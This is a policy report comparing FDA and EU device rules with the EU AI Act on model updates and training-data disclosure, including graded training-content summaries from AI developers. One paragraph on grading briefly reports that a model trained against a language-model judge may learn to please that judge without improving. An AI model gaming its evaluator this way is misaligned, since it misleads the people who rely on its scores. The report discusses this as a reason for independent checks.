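Under the device regulations' own test, an update may count as a "significant change" and require a new assessment, and the cost often leads makers to keep the model static, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The official guidance on significant changes covers only older certificates during the transition to the current regulation. For other devices, a maker relies mainly on its quality management system and its notified body's judgment. The X-ray firm's retraining could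 therefore be a planned change under the AI Act and a significant one under device law, in which case the exemption would save the firm little.

The Commission's pending proposal to revise the device regulations would reduce this conflict by adding change control plans to device law. The plans would help only with changes that a maker can foresee when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee their changes at that stage.

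### When a general-purpose model changes

A developer can release a new version of a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval. It has to keep its technical documentation up to date. It should also update its training-content summary if it trains a released model further on data that would change the summary. The Commission's July 2025 template sets a six-month interval for these updates, or a shorter one if the new data require a materially significant update. The summary can therefore be out of date for the version people are using.

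Under the Commission's guidelines from the same month, a model's life begins with its main training run and includes later training by the same developer. A developer can therefore release a version that is much better at writing software, or much worse at Kazakh, without legally creating a new model.

A different rule applies when another firm modifies the model. Under the guidelines, that firm becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, with duties for its modification, if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A rule of thumb shows how high this threshold is. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens of training data needs:

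6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

A hospital group that trained this model further on 10 billion tokens of medical text would use 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.04% of the number used in the original training. The group would reach the threshold only at about 8.3 trillion tokens.

Firms can calculate in advance whether the one-third rule applies to them, and it spares thousands of small firms a developer's paperwork. But it is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Training on ten billion tokens could considerably alter how a model answers questions about drug doses. Medical device regulators ask whether a change could affect safety, however little computation it took. The one-third rule determines who must document a change to a general-purpose model, but nobody has to show that the new version is as good as the old one.

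### Limits for abilities nobody listed

A developer of a frontier model could adopt, almost unchanged, the limits in the X-ray firm's plan on how much worse a new version may be. Before training begins, the developer could commit to letting accuracy fall by no more than 3 points overall and 5 points in any of 40 languages. It would have the tests ready and could run both versions on the same questions.

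If each of 40 languages has an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, a harmless update would fail in at least one language 87% of the time. The developer would need larger tests, or a rule written in advance for retesting the update on new questions in any language where it failed.

It would also have to choose its graders carefully. Developers often use a language model to judge open-ended answers, and if the same judge guided the training, the new version may have learned to produce answers that score well with that judge even if they are no better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that when a model judge selects an update to a medical device, the maker should document an independent clinical evaluation of the change. The evidence that models exploit such judges in medicine comes mainly from preprints, but an independent check is a sensible precaution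 for other models too.

The list of permitted changes is much harder to transfer to frontier models. Developers train new versions largely to add abilities, and they may discover some of these only after release. In the patient monitor example, the FDA requires a new application for the unplanned ability. This works because the maker controls what the device does and can keep nurses from seeing predictions by leaving that function switched off. But anyone can use a new ability of a conversational model by typing the right request, even if the developer hasn't noticed or advertised it.

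A developer could respond by setting ceilings as well as floors. For example, it might commit to a full safety assessment if a new version can find and exploit more than a stated share of the flaws in a set of test programs. Developers of models with systemic risk already agree to a version of this if they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which has them define tiers of risk in advance based on what a model can do. But a ceiling works only for an ability that someone has thought of and can test. Rerunning benchmarks on modified generative devices, which the FDA's 2026 discussion paper suggests makers could do, has the same limit.

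For other abilities, the developer has to look for changes. It can give both versions a large and varied set of requests and have people study the cases where the answers differ most. It can also release the new version to a small group first and keep the old one ready, as the FDA suggests when it asks about plans to restore a previous version. A developer that publishes the model for download cannot use this last safeguard, because it cannot recall the copies.

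Prespecified limits could therefore work for routine updates to a frontier model, to detect lost performance and trigger closer review. They could not justify approving a much more capable model in advance, because the people setting the limits would not know what they were approving. Their value would also depend on who enforced them. The X-ray firm cannot legally release its failed version. A developer that exceeded its own limit could raise the limit and release the model anyway, unless a regulator or a contract held it to the original figure.

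## What device makers publish, and how complete it is

Most of the records described so far are confidential. A device maker shows them to the FDA or a notified body, while hospitals, patients and outside researchers have to rely on what is public. In the United States, the main public record is a summary that the FDA posts online for most devices it authorises. Li, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 summaries of AI-enabled devices in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The summaries averaged 11.3 pages and the shortest had three, while a full application often runs to hundreds.

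### What the FDA wants in the summary

The maker of a 510(k) device writes the summary itself. Regulations require the summary to include enough detail for a reader to understand why the device is substantially equivalent to an older one, which the maker can explain without writing much about training data.

In Section XIII of its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that makers add:

- a statement that the device uses AI, and for what;
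- the type of model and its limitations;
- the size, source and demographic make-up of the development and test data, compared with the patients the device is for;
- how the maker kept the test data independent of the training data;
- how certain the model's predictions are;
- how the maker will update the model.

Makers should leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FDA does not say in that section whether, for example, the names of hospitals that supplied training data count as confidential, so makers have some discretion.

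The agency also suggests presenting this information in a model card, a short structured description of a model. The sample card in Appendix E has fields for the device's version and intended use, its accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases, patient groups that the data cover poorly, risks and plans for updates. The last part describes the development data, including their sources, sample size, reference standard and representativeness. The card is optional, and the FDA warns makers not to treat its example as a template.

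### One summary, item by item

Appendix F contains a complete 510(k) summary for a fictional device. The software screens adults for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall, by analysing a ten-second ECG. The FDA wrote the example to show makers what to include, so its gaps are informative too.

| Item | What a reader learns about the training data | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
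| Size | 30,000 patients, of whom half were in the training set proper; 20% had the disease | How many patients the maker excluded, and why |
| Source | Clinical databases of two hospital networks | The networks' names and the years of collection |
| Patients | Sex, race and age | Other illnesses and the severity of the disease |
| Equipment | Nothing | Which ECG machines recorded the data |
| Reference standard | A heart ultrasound within 30 days of the ECG, showing a wall at least 15 mm thick | Who read the ultrasounds, and how often readers agreed |
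| Independence | That the training and test data were independent | How the maker ensured this |
| Cleaning and consent | Nothing | Anything about either |

This is enough information for a careful reader to find problems. Patients over 79 made up 10% of the development data but 19% of the test data, and the software's sensitivity for them was 82.1%, the lowest of any age group. Yet the sample card lists only patients under 40 as a group whose results may be uncertain, although the software did better for them than for patients over 79.

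Readers can also estimate how uncertain the subgroup results are. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients made up 0.3% of the 25,000 people in the test, or about 75. If 20% of them had the disease, as in the whole sample, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% comes from about 15 people, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 59% to 95%. The FDA left placeholders for these intervals, which it tells makers to fill in.

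A table in the summary lists sensitivity as 87% for the new software and 82% for the older device. But the 87% comes from the development data, and sensitivity in the independent test was 84%. A reader who looked only at the table would think the advantage was five percentage points instead of two.

The maker also excluded people with pacemakers from the test. The software's official indications do not mention pacemakers, so a cardiologist could learn of the exclusion only from the study description.

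The FDA calls the two training networks Hospital A and Hospital B and labels the five test sites A to E, so it is unclear whether A and B are the same hospitals in both lists. If they are, 41% of the test patients came from networks that had also supplied training data. The agency probably reused the letters without meaning anything by it, but a reader of a real summary couldn't tell, because the maker asserts independence without explaining it.

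### What real summaries contain

Real summaries usually contain much less than this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that, of the 691 devices the FDA had authorised by 2023, fewer than half had summaries that gave the number of patients in the maker's study. Among those that gave a number, the median was 300. Almarie and colleagues extracted the same kind of information by hand from the summaries of all 168 devices they counted for 2024.

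Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, searched the summaries, the makers' websites and published papers for information on how the data for 98 radiology devices that detect, diagnose or triage disease had been labelled. They found no maker that had published its instructions to annotators, and only one that gave access to its training data. For 56 devices, they found no explanation of how the maker had established the correct answers. For another 27, the maker mentioned experts but not their qualifications. The X-ray firm's record of two independent readers, their kappa and a third reader for disagreements would be exceptional if the firm published it.

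The trade publisher OPEN MINDS reports a similar result for devices used with dementia patients. Researchers who searched FDA summaries and journal articles found no information on training or validation data for 12 of 24 devices.

| Information the maker published | Share of devices | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older device used for comparison | 97.5% | 159 devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 | Almarie and colleagues |
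| Patients' sex | 43.5% | 168 devices from 2024 | Almarie and colleagues |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 15.5% | 168 devices from 2024 | Almarie and colleagues |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 29.2% | 168 devices from 2024 | Almarie and colleagues |
| Number of patients in the study | 46.7% | 691 devices up to 2023 | *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* |
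| Locations of study sites | 18.4% | 691 devices up to 2023 | *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* |
| Any account of the reference standard | 43% | 98 radiology devices up to 2023 | Youssef and colleagues |
| Any information on training or validation data | 50% | 24 dementia devices | OPEN MINDS |

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look, because sensitivity and specificity do not suit some devices, such as those that outline an organ on a scan. But this does not explain missing information about training data or patients' ages, since every trained model has training data and every set of patients has an age range.

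Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent count in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*. They searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for keywords, then judged by hand whether the summaries contained real evidence on any of six principles, including fairness, robustness and traceability. They set aside 586 summaries without such evidence and found none in 128 of the remaining 519. By their reading, 65% of all the summaries had no evidence on any of the six principles.

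The paper's percentages are shares of the 519, which makes reporting look better than it was. Traceability, which includes data provenance, appears in 8.3% of the 519 but only 3.9% of all 1,105. Even 3.9% is a generous estimate of how often data provenance was reported, because a maker could also qualify by describing version control or audit procedures.

### Whether reporting has improved

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, including that users should receive clear, essential information. Since then, makers have published more about patients and test sites. Almarie and colleagues found that makers reported race or ethnicity for 15.5% of devices, and compare this with 3.6% in an earlier review of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Salih and colleagues scored 519 summaries and found that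 the share with evidence on fairness, mostly results by subgroup, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

Li and colleagues looked at a longer period. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to extract information about how makers tested their devices from all 1,227 summaries. Wu and colleagues had done this by hand for 130 summaries in 2021. The share of summaries that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share describing a prospective study, which collects new data to test the device, stayed near 10%. The model's answers about multi-site testing matched those of human annotators in 90% of 78 sampled summaries, so it is accurate enough to show a change this large. But the rise could mean that makers tested at more sites, that they wrote more about their testing, or both.

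Reporting of other information did not improve. Salih and colleagues found that the share of summaries with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%, and that evidence on traceability stayed rare. The odds that a summary covered at least three of the six principles did not change measurably from year to year. Publishing the principles may have encouraged makers to report subgroup results, though none of these studies can separate that effect from the effect of growing public concern about bias. There is little sign that publishing them led makers to say more about where their data came from.

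### What is public in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers of implantable devices and devices in the highest risk class to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance. Most diagnostic software is in a lower class. The technical documentation that the notified body reads for this software stays confidential, so the public has to rely largely on what the maker chooses to release.

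Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, measured how much device makers publish. They searched the makers' websites, open-access papers and EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, for answers to 55 questions about each of 14 radiology products. All 14 were in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class, and had the CE mark that a device needs for sale in the EU. A product scored one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one.

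The median product scored 29.1% of the available points, and the best scored 60.9%. At least partial information was public on:

- the locations the training data came from, for 5 of the 14 products;
- the period in which the maker collected the data, for 3;
- how annotators labelled the data, for 3;
- patients' consent, for 4.

By contrast, the makers of all 14 products had published at least a partial description of the software's inputs and outputs. One researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each maker's website, so the study may have missed some material, but probably not enough to change the result.

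EUDAMED listed only four of the products in January 2023, when registration was still voluntary, and its entries contained nothing about how the makers had developed or tested them. Most of the useful information came from scientific papers, but the three lowest-scoring products had no published papers. Papers were scarce more generally. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a review in which only 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products had peer-reviewed evidence of performance.

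The AI Act will do more to inform deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, than to inform the public. From August 2028, Article 13 will require makers of high-risk devices to give deployers clear instructions covering each device's performance and known limitations. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that these instructions include information on the datasets. *Guiding AI in radiology*, the European Society of Radiology's advice on the Act, suggests that makers use model cards showing the age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. A hospital could then check whether those patients resemble its own. A researcher who wanted to compare 50 products would still have to ask each maker or find a hospital willing to share the information.

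### What the regulator sees and the public does not

A maker's file may be more complete than its public summary. Salih and colleagues make this point about their own results, and *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* acknowledges that public documents cannot show all the evidence that FDA reviewers considered. For example, a reviewer may have seen a full age breakdown that the maker left out of its summary. Confidential records could be enough if the only purpose of documentation were to let a competent authority decide whether a device may go on sale.

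The FDA decides whether a device is acceptable for a national population. That isn't enough for a children's hospital or a clinic on a reservation, which needs to know whether the device is acceptable for its own patients. Outsiders also can't check how closely the FDA examined the training data, particularly for devices it cleared before it issued the detailed draft in 2025. Outside readers could help find weaknesses. In the fictional ECG summary, anyone with the two age tables can spot the weakness in patients over 79.

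Trade secrets explain only part of why most makers have published little about their data. A maker may have good reason to hide how it selected or labelled its data, and the name of a hospital partner could help a competitor, but the age range of the patients seems much less likely to. Makers of 26 devices from 2024 published the race or ethnicity of their patients, so they apparently didn't consider it too sensitive. Makers also have a commercial reason to publish, since the FDA says that appropriate information of this kind has been shown to more than double people's willingness to use a device.

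Device makers probably don't publish more because nobody requires them to. Of the 159 devices that went through 510(k) in 2024, 97.5% had a summary identifying the older device used for comparison, which the maker needs for its legal argument. Only 15.5% of that year's devices had a summary that reported race or ethnicity. The comparison is not entirely fair, because naming an older device takes one line, whereas some makers may never have collected data on race, and the FDA's detailed recommendations for the summary came only in January 2025. But effort alone doesn't explain a gap of 82 points, especially when fewer than half of the summaries gave the patients' sex, which hospitals routinely record.

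Rules for general-purpose models should therefore not assume that good private records will lead to good public ones. Developers could keep excellent technical documentation for the AI Office while the public learns almost nothing from it. If outsiders need a particular fact, the rules have to require developers to publish it.

The field also has to be specific. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines what AI vendors tell public bodies about their products. When asked what data it had used for training, one vendor of software that detects objects in cities identified no sources. It replied that its staff had curated proprietary datasets by proprietary methods, legally and to a standard above industry best practice.

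A form with narrow fields makes this kind of answer harder to give. The American College of Radiology has drawn one up for its transparency initiative, and a document on the FDA's website lists its fields, which include the number of training cases and their age range. For a field that requires a number, a maker must either enter one or leave a visible blank. Some makers will not have the information, so the form should let them enter "not recorded", which would also be useful to a hospital choosing between two products.

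## What developers of general-purpose models publish about training data

The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to fill in a public form about their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the fields. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers must use this template.

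The duty applies to open-source models too. A summary has to cover every stage of training, from initial training on web text to later training on human preferences. It doesn't have to cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

### The three parts of the template

In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, names any earlier model it built on, and gives the date the model went on the EU market. It then ticks the kinds of data it used (text, images, audio or video) and a size range for each. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The developer also gives the month it last collected data and describes the languages covered. It has to describe regional or demographic characteristics only where that information is readily available, relevant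 and practicable to provide.

The size ranges are very broad. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times as much text as the bottom, and the highest range has no upper limit. In *Grok 4.5 AI Act training data*, Maynard compared 11 models and found six in the highest range and five in the middle one. The six included Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters.

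The second part covers six kinds of source:

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest | The size of each dataset |
| Private datasets from other firms | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders, and of what kind; for other private data, names if already public, otherwise a general description | Licensors' names and the terms |
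| Data it crawled from the web | Crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of website; the largest domains | Individual pages and works; smaller domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | The amount |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced the data, if they are on the market; information about any others | The amount, and the prompts |
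| Other sources, such as labels it paid people to write | A description in prose | Anything more specific |

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used.

The third part covers data processing. EU copyright law generally allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, so the developer explains how it found and respected opt-outs. It also describes how it removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers.

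### The list of crawled domains

A site owner who wants to know whether a developer took its content will look first at the developer's list of domains. The developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small or medium-sized firm must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer crawled as many domains as Common Crawl did in August 2026, it would list about 3.3 million of them, while a small firm that crawled the same number would list 1,000.

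In *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out that the Commission had not made clear whether developers should rank domains separately for each kind of data or all together, or how they should measure size. A few minutes of video can take up more storage than a shelf of novels, so a single ranking by file size would favour video sites and could push many newspapers off the list. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the campaign group Open Future said it had proposed a separate, weighted list for each kind of data.

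A more serious limitation is that the list covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. The Commission treats Common Crawl's archives as public datasets, so a developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would give a name and a link but no domains. Readers could work out the domains from Common Crawl's public index if they knew which monthly snapshots the developer had used. The Commission asks for each large dataset's "identifier/name", which for the August snapshot could be CC-MAIN-2026-34, but a developer might argue that "Common Crawl" is sufficient.

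### Where developers can stay general

The Commission kept many fields general on purpose. Recital 107 of the AI Act says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. Developers therefore don't have to reveal the exact mix of their sources or how they curated them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain that is missing from the list.

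Disclosures give the least detail about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the agreements they signed. That makes sense for a publisher checking on its own books, but it doesn't help a hospital find out whether a model learned from current or old medical textbooks.

Some developers are even more general than the template allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes its unnamed private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and says OpenAI accessed them lawfully. The Commission wants this description to cover the nature of the content, such as whether it includes personal data or copyrighted works, and its languages where applicable. OpenAI mentioned neither in that field. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* uses the same wording, changing only the model's name, so readers cannot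 tell whether the two models were trained on different private data.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The most thorough check on these summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template into 242 questions, each about one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score, which measures whether people can act on what they read.

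Under the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, an assessor gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies it by a weight from 1 to 25, depending on the question's importance. In a section with only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer that scored 1 on the first question and 0 on the second would score 25/26, or 96%. The lab converts the percentages to letter grades, with A+ starting at 95%, C+ at 60%, C at 50%, D+ at 40% and D at 25%, and gives an F for anything lower.

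The lab's grades need some care in reading:

- The lab chose the weights by judgement. One person scored each of the first summaries and a second checked the result with the first, so there is no measure of independent agreement like the kappa that the FDA's questions about labels would produce.
- The lab counts optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers that volunteer more. A developer that gave only the legal minimum would lose marks, so a C does not prove a breach of the law.
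- Questions that do not apply drop out of the score. A developer that never crawled the web can answer "no" and get full marks for transparency in that section, while one that runs crawlers has many more fields to get wrong.
- The lab assumes that entries are correct unless something contradicts them. A tidy and consistent summary could get a high grade even if parts of it were false.

### Small open developers and the leading laboratories

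In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade, including one that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the AI Act. The document for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for its Phi-4 model, scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. At one point where the template called for information about data sources, Microsoft stated only that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

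In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They argued that if small teams could produce a good summary, well-funded laboratories could too. The duty to publish a summary was in force, but the European Commission could not yet enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had already criticised the developers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 for not publishing summaries, since all three had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

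The leading laboratories have since published summaries. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries, up from 39 in early August, though 20 were Microsoft's. The lab had graded 64 of the 80. The table shows a selection of developers.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+, A | A+ |
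| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+, B+ |
| Bria AI | 2 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | One C+, seven C | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

None of the 21 graded summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above a C+ on either scale. Nine of the 64 summaries got an A or A+ on at least one scale, and all nine came from smaller developers.

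Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 both scored 100% for transparency on crawled data and on user data and received no score for usefulness, apparently because their developers had answered that they used neither. The form is harder to complete for a laboratory with its own crawlers, millions of users and several private data suppliers.

But scoring is only part of the explanation. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* evaluation gives OpenAI's summary 93% for transparency on synthetic and other data, so the company could complete a complicated section well. The summary scored 73% for transparency and only 24% for usefulness on crawled data, where copyright disputes are most likely. This pattern fits Orr's argument in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to keep their data secret.

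The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. The lab calls this list preliminary. Some of these models may not need their own summary, because models can share one if its content would be identical for each. The list may also be too short, because it includes no models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot, which have no summaries on the tracker. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese firm, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

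### What is usually missing

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) describes the most common gaps in the public summaries. Developers may have fixed some of them since.

Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages their models were trained on.

No developer had listed the domains it crawled. For those that ran their own crawlers, this is the clearest failure to follow the template, which requires the list. The omission also makes allegations of scraping harder to check. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries listed no domains.

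Some developers, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. Site owners generally need a crawler's name to block it through a robots.txt file, so a missing name makes it harder to opt out.

Other entries were too vague to rely on. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so a rightsholder, or someone whose personal data is in the training set, cannot tell whether Microsoft used the method on the model in question. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

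The summaries were also hard to find. The Commission wants developers to publish them prominently on their official websites and alongside the model wherever they distribute it. The lab found OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act. Google had published one document for a whole family of models, although it had trained them in significantly different ways.

*Recommendations*, the AI Accountability Lab's advice to the AI Office, proposes a central website for all the summaries, with an online form to guide developers. The site would make missing summaries obvious, but it would not make the entries more specific, as the many thin device summaries on the FDA's site show. To make them more specific, the lab wants the AI Office to add more structured questions and a guide to what each field should contain.

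### Developers' replies and enforcement

In January 2026, six months after the Commission published the template, the news site Euractiv asked about the missing summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues recount that Google and OpenAI replied that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply.

The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and can order corrections. It will not check whether the developer used a particular book or photograph, so rightsholders have to pursue that themselves, in court or through mediation.

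The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose models, describes the office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

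That week the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

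In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating. These requests put pressure on companies that have published nothing. They are a weaker test of whether the Commission will accept a summary that fills in every box but gives little information. Until the Commission rejects such a summary, other developers have little reason to write a more informative one.

### California's law and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

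California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and whether any of it is copyrighted, private or synthetic.

The company xAI challenged the law in federal court. It argued that the required summary would expose trade secrets, which it says the Fifth Amendment protects, and that the First Amendment bars the state from compelling it to publish the summary. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026, Orr reports, and the company is appealing. The trade-secret argument matters beyond California because developers could make a similar objection to almost any specific field in a public form.

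So far, though, developers have had to reveal almost no secrets to comply. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets that contain trillions of tokens, include data that "may be protected by copyright" and may include personal information. It covers the company's systems in general, whereas each of OpenAI's EU summaries is for a named model. A photographer could learn from the California summary only that her pictures might be in the datasets. The EU template is more demanding, at least on paper, because it requires developers to name datasets, crawlers and domains.

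Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how open they are about their models. According to Orr, the December 2025 edition found that training data remained among the most opaque subjects, particularly how developers had acquired it and what its characteristics were. That edition preceded the leading laboratories' EU summaries, so the index cannot yet show whether the template has made a difference.

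Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would achieve much, because existing summaries list what went into a dataset without explaining why. Developers do not say, for example, how their crawlers prioritize pages. Orr cites research suggesting that such priorities can give too much weight to older, well-linked sites in English. The X-ray firm, by contrast, has to explain why an existing database suits its product. Reasons like these let others challenge a decision, but the EU template has no field for them. Still, the reasons are of little use to a rightsholder without a list of contents, and most developers have not yet provided a usable one.

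### The template and the FDA's list compared

The next table compares the template with the recommendations in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. The comparison is uneven because everything in the template is public, while the FDA recommends including only some of the items on its list in a device's public summary.

| Field | FDA draft guidance | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every collection site, named consistently | Large public datasets, crawlers and the largest crawled domains; no names for licensed sources |
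| Dates | Period of collection | Crawling period and the latest month of collection; dates of public datasets only in some cases |
| Size | Number of cases in each dataset | One of three ranges for each kind of data |
| People and conditions | Age, sex, race, illness, equipment and site | Languages; regional or demographic details if readily available |
| Selection | Who and what the maker included or excluded | General approach, if the developer used only part of a large public dataset |
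| Cleaning | Rules for incorrect, duplicate and missing records | Removal of illegal content only |
| Labels | Reference standard, annotators' qualifications and how far they agreed | A description in prose of commissioned labels |
| Synthetic data | How the maker produced them and why they suit the purpose | Which models produced them |
| User data | No separate item | Whether the developer used them, and from which services |
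| Permission | A reference to separate rules on consent and ethics review | How the developer respected copyright opt-outs; whether it has licences |
| Independence of test data | How the maker split the data and restricted access | Nothing |
| Match with intended users | Comparison of the data with the patients the device is for | Nothing |
| Performance | Results by subgroup, with confidence intervals | Nothing |

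The template requires more information than the FDA's list about copyright, crawling and user data, but less about almost everything that affects how well the product works. Developers publish test results for their models elsewhere and must give the AI Office a fuller, confidential file, but the template has no field that connects the data with the results.

### Whom each set of fields serves

The two lists differ because they serve different purposes. A reviewer can use the FDA's list to judge whether a device is safe and effective for its intended patients. The Commission designed its template to help people exercise their rights under EU law. Its explanatory notice lists copyright holders first, then people whose personal data may be in the training set. The Commission also hopes to help researchers, competitors and firms that build on a model, but the template has fewer fields specifically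 for them.

A novelist reading a summary of training data wants to know whether the developer copied her books, even if they had no noticeable effect on the model. A doctor wants to know whether the model gives correct doses for children, and would learn little from a list of three million domains. A summary could get an A+ from the AI Accountability Lab and still be useless to the doctor, because the lab grades usefulness according to the purposes of the AI Act.

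For the same reason, stricter enforcement alone would not turn the template into a safety document. Even if every developer listed its domains, the lists would not show how accurately the models answer questions in Kazakh. To cover that, the template would need new fields for test results by language and for the separation of test data from training data.

Some existing fields could serve both purposes if developers completed them properly. In the optional comments for Bielik, a Polish model, the SpeakLeash project said that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. From this, a Kashubian speaker can learn that the model was trained on at least some Kashubian text, and a legal publisher can learn where to look for its own texts. The Common Crawl version is useful to even more people, because a newspaper can use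 the snapshot's label to check whether its articles were in the crawl, and an evaluator can do the same for benchmark questions.

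## Documenting a product built on another firm's model

Suppose the X-ray firm also wants to sell software that drafts the radiologist's report on a chest film. It cannot afford to train a model that writes good medical English, so it rents one that runs on a frontier developer's servers. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks a maker that uses a pre-trained model to name the pre-training dataset and explain how it obtained the model. The firm can use its contract to explain how it obtained the model, but to name the dataset it has little more than the developer's training-content summary, which may list Common Crawl without a date and describe private datasets only in general terms.

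About a week after the draft appeared, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the draft did not directly address third-party foundation models or the practical limits on disclosing where data came from.

The gap affects the firm's other records too. If the model was trained on the public X-ray reports that the firm uses as test cases, the test results will look too good. The supplier also controls more than the training data. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a third-party model can affect what a device refuses to do, which content it allows, how it formats its output and which version is running. A model that avoids describing injuries to children, for example, might leave out the rib fractures that suggest abuse.

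### Software of unknown provenance

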